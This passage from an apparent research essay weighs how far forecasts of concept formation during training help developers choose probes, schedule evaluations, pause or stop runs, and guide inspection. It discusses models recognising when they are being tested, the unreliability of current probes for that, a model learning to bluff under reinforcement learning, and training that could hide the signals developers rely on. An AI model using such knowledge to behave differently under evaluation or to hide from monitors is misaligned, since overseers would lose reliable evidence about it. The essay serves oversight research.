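A developer gains very little from forecasting which layer will hold a representation. A model computes activations at every layer when it processes a prompt, so the developer can record them all at once and fit a separate probe to each layer. This takes little compute compared with training, though the developer should test the chosen layer on fresh prompts.

A forecast could replace this search only if it identified the best layer almost exactly. Kumar's estimate for deception was far too imprecise for that. Even a much better forecast would save only a few minutes of computing.

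Theory could be more helpful in choosing the kind of probe. If a concept lies along a curve, a straight direction will capture only part of it, and a developer who expects this can use a different classifier. It would also help to know how long a probe will keep working, for example whether the direction for evaluation awareness settles after supervised fine-tuning in other models, as it did in Olmo 3. But developers can check this by refitting the probe at each training stage, so a forecast wouldn't save much work.

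### Scheduling evaluations

Some evaluations need weeks of work by experts, so a developer can't repeat them at every checkpoint. Suppose the developer can test a model ten times during a training run, and a forecaster expects a capability to emerge between 40% and 60% of the way through. The developer can space the tests evenly or concentrate them in that window. The delays below are the average time from emergence to the next test, as a share of the run, assuming the capability is equally likely to emerge at any point inside the window, or at any point outside it.

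| Tests inside the window | Tests outside | Delay if the forecast is right | Delay if it is wrong | Accuracy needed to beat even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (even spacing) | 8 | 5% | 5% | – |
| 6 | 4 | 1.7% | 10% | 60% |
| 8 | 2 | 1.25% | 20% | 80% |

The forecaster would therefore have to be right in at least 60 to 80% of runs, with a window only a fifth as long as the run. Models learn skills in a fairly stable order, but nobody has shown that they can predict the timing of a safety-relevant concept this well. If long delays are much worse than short ones, the forecast would have to be even better.

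Frequent, simple checks reduce the need for a forecast. A developer can probe every saved checkpoint and count how often the model mentions being tested, then begin the expensive evaluation when either measure rises. Nanda's team similarly searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning and found some evaluation awareness. But probes give useful warnings only if they are accurate, and Donnelly and colleagues' results suggest that current probes for evaluation awareness are unreliable.

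A developer might use a forecast to finish behavioural tests before the model can recognise them. But the model will be less capable then, so its good behaviour is only limited evidence about the finished model. Waiting until post-training begins may also be too late, since Heidari and colleagues could already separate tests from ordinary prompts in the base versions of Olmo 3.

### Stopping a run

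Stopping a large run is expensive, so false alarms matter more here than in the other decisions. Suppose one run in 20 would produce a dangerous model, and a forecast flags 90% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 runs, it would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 45 of the 140 warnings, or 32%, would be correct.

If an inspection of the current checkpoint is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, a run that fails both checks has an 81% chance of being dangerous. But the mistakes may not be independent. If the forecaster and the inspector both mistake the format of exam questions for evaluation awareness, the second warning adds very little evidence.

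A 32% chance of a dangerous model might be enough reason to stop if the harm would be great, but the developer can usually pause first. The weights are already saved, so a pause delays training and leaves processors idle but doesn't lose the run. During the pause, the developer can steer and ablate the model to find out what its behaviour depends on. A forecast can estimate what would happen if training continued, which inspection can't.

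Sometimes the developer can use that estimate to avoid stopping training. If Bottman and Oblomkov's rule predicted that reinforcement learning would teach a model to bluff, the developer could change the rewards and continue training without forecasting a representation.

### Using forecasts to direct inspection

The two approaches can work together. A forecaster predicts which concepts are likely to form and when, and inspectors check those first. Disagreements between forecasts and inspections are also informative. If a developer had predicted that Claude 4 would learn to refuse harmful system prompts by a certain checkpoint, and then found that it hadn't, the developer would have had reason to look for missing data. Anthropic's behavioural tests found the problem anyway, so the main benefit would have been finding it sooner.

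Some people would go further and use what they find to control training while it is under way. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* describes this as a way to steer a process that developers now correct only occasionally and with poor visibility. Goodfire develops this technology, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Controlling training this way could also favor models in which the signals developers rely on are hidden.

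Combining the approaches can also narrow an inspection, because inspectors with a list of predicted concepts may stop looking for others. A confident but wrong forecast could leave them worse off than no forecast. To prevent this, a developer would have to reserve part of the budget for searches that ignore the forecast, such as reading the features of a sparse autoencoder. The budget then has to cover the forecast, the inspection it guides, and these separate searches.

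Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to check. Suppose a forecaster warns that certain documents will produce an unwanted representation, the developer removes them, and the representation doesn't form. The forecast may have been right, or the representation might not have formed even if the documents had stayed. To find out, the developer would have to train another model with the documents, and few companies would do that for a frontier model just to test a forecast.

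The easiest version of the combined strategy needs almost no theory. Before each stage of training, a developer writes down what the next inspection should find, based on what happened in the previous model. The inspection is needed anyway, so this adds little work. Comparing the forecast with the results would show when the new model differs from the previous one, but this method couldn't predict a concept that the previous model didn't have.
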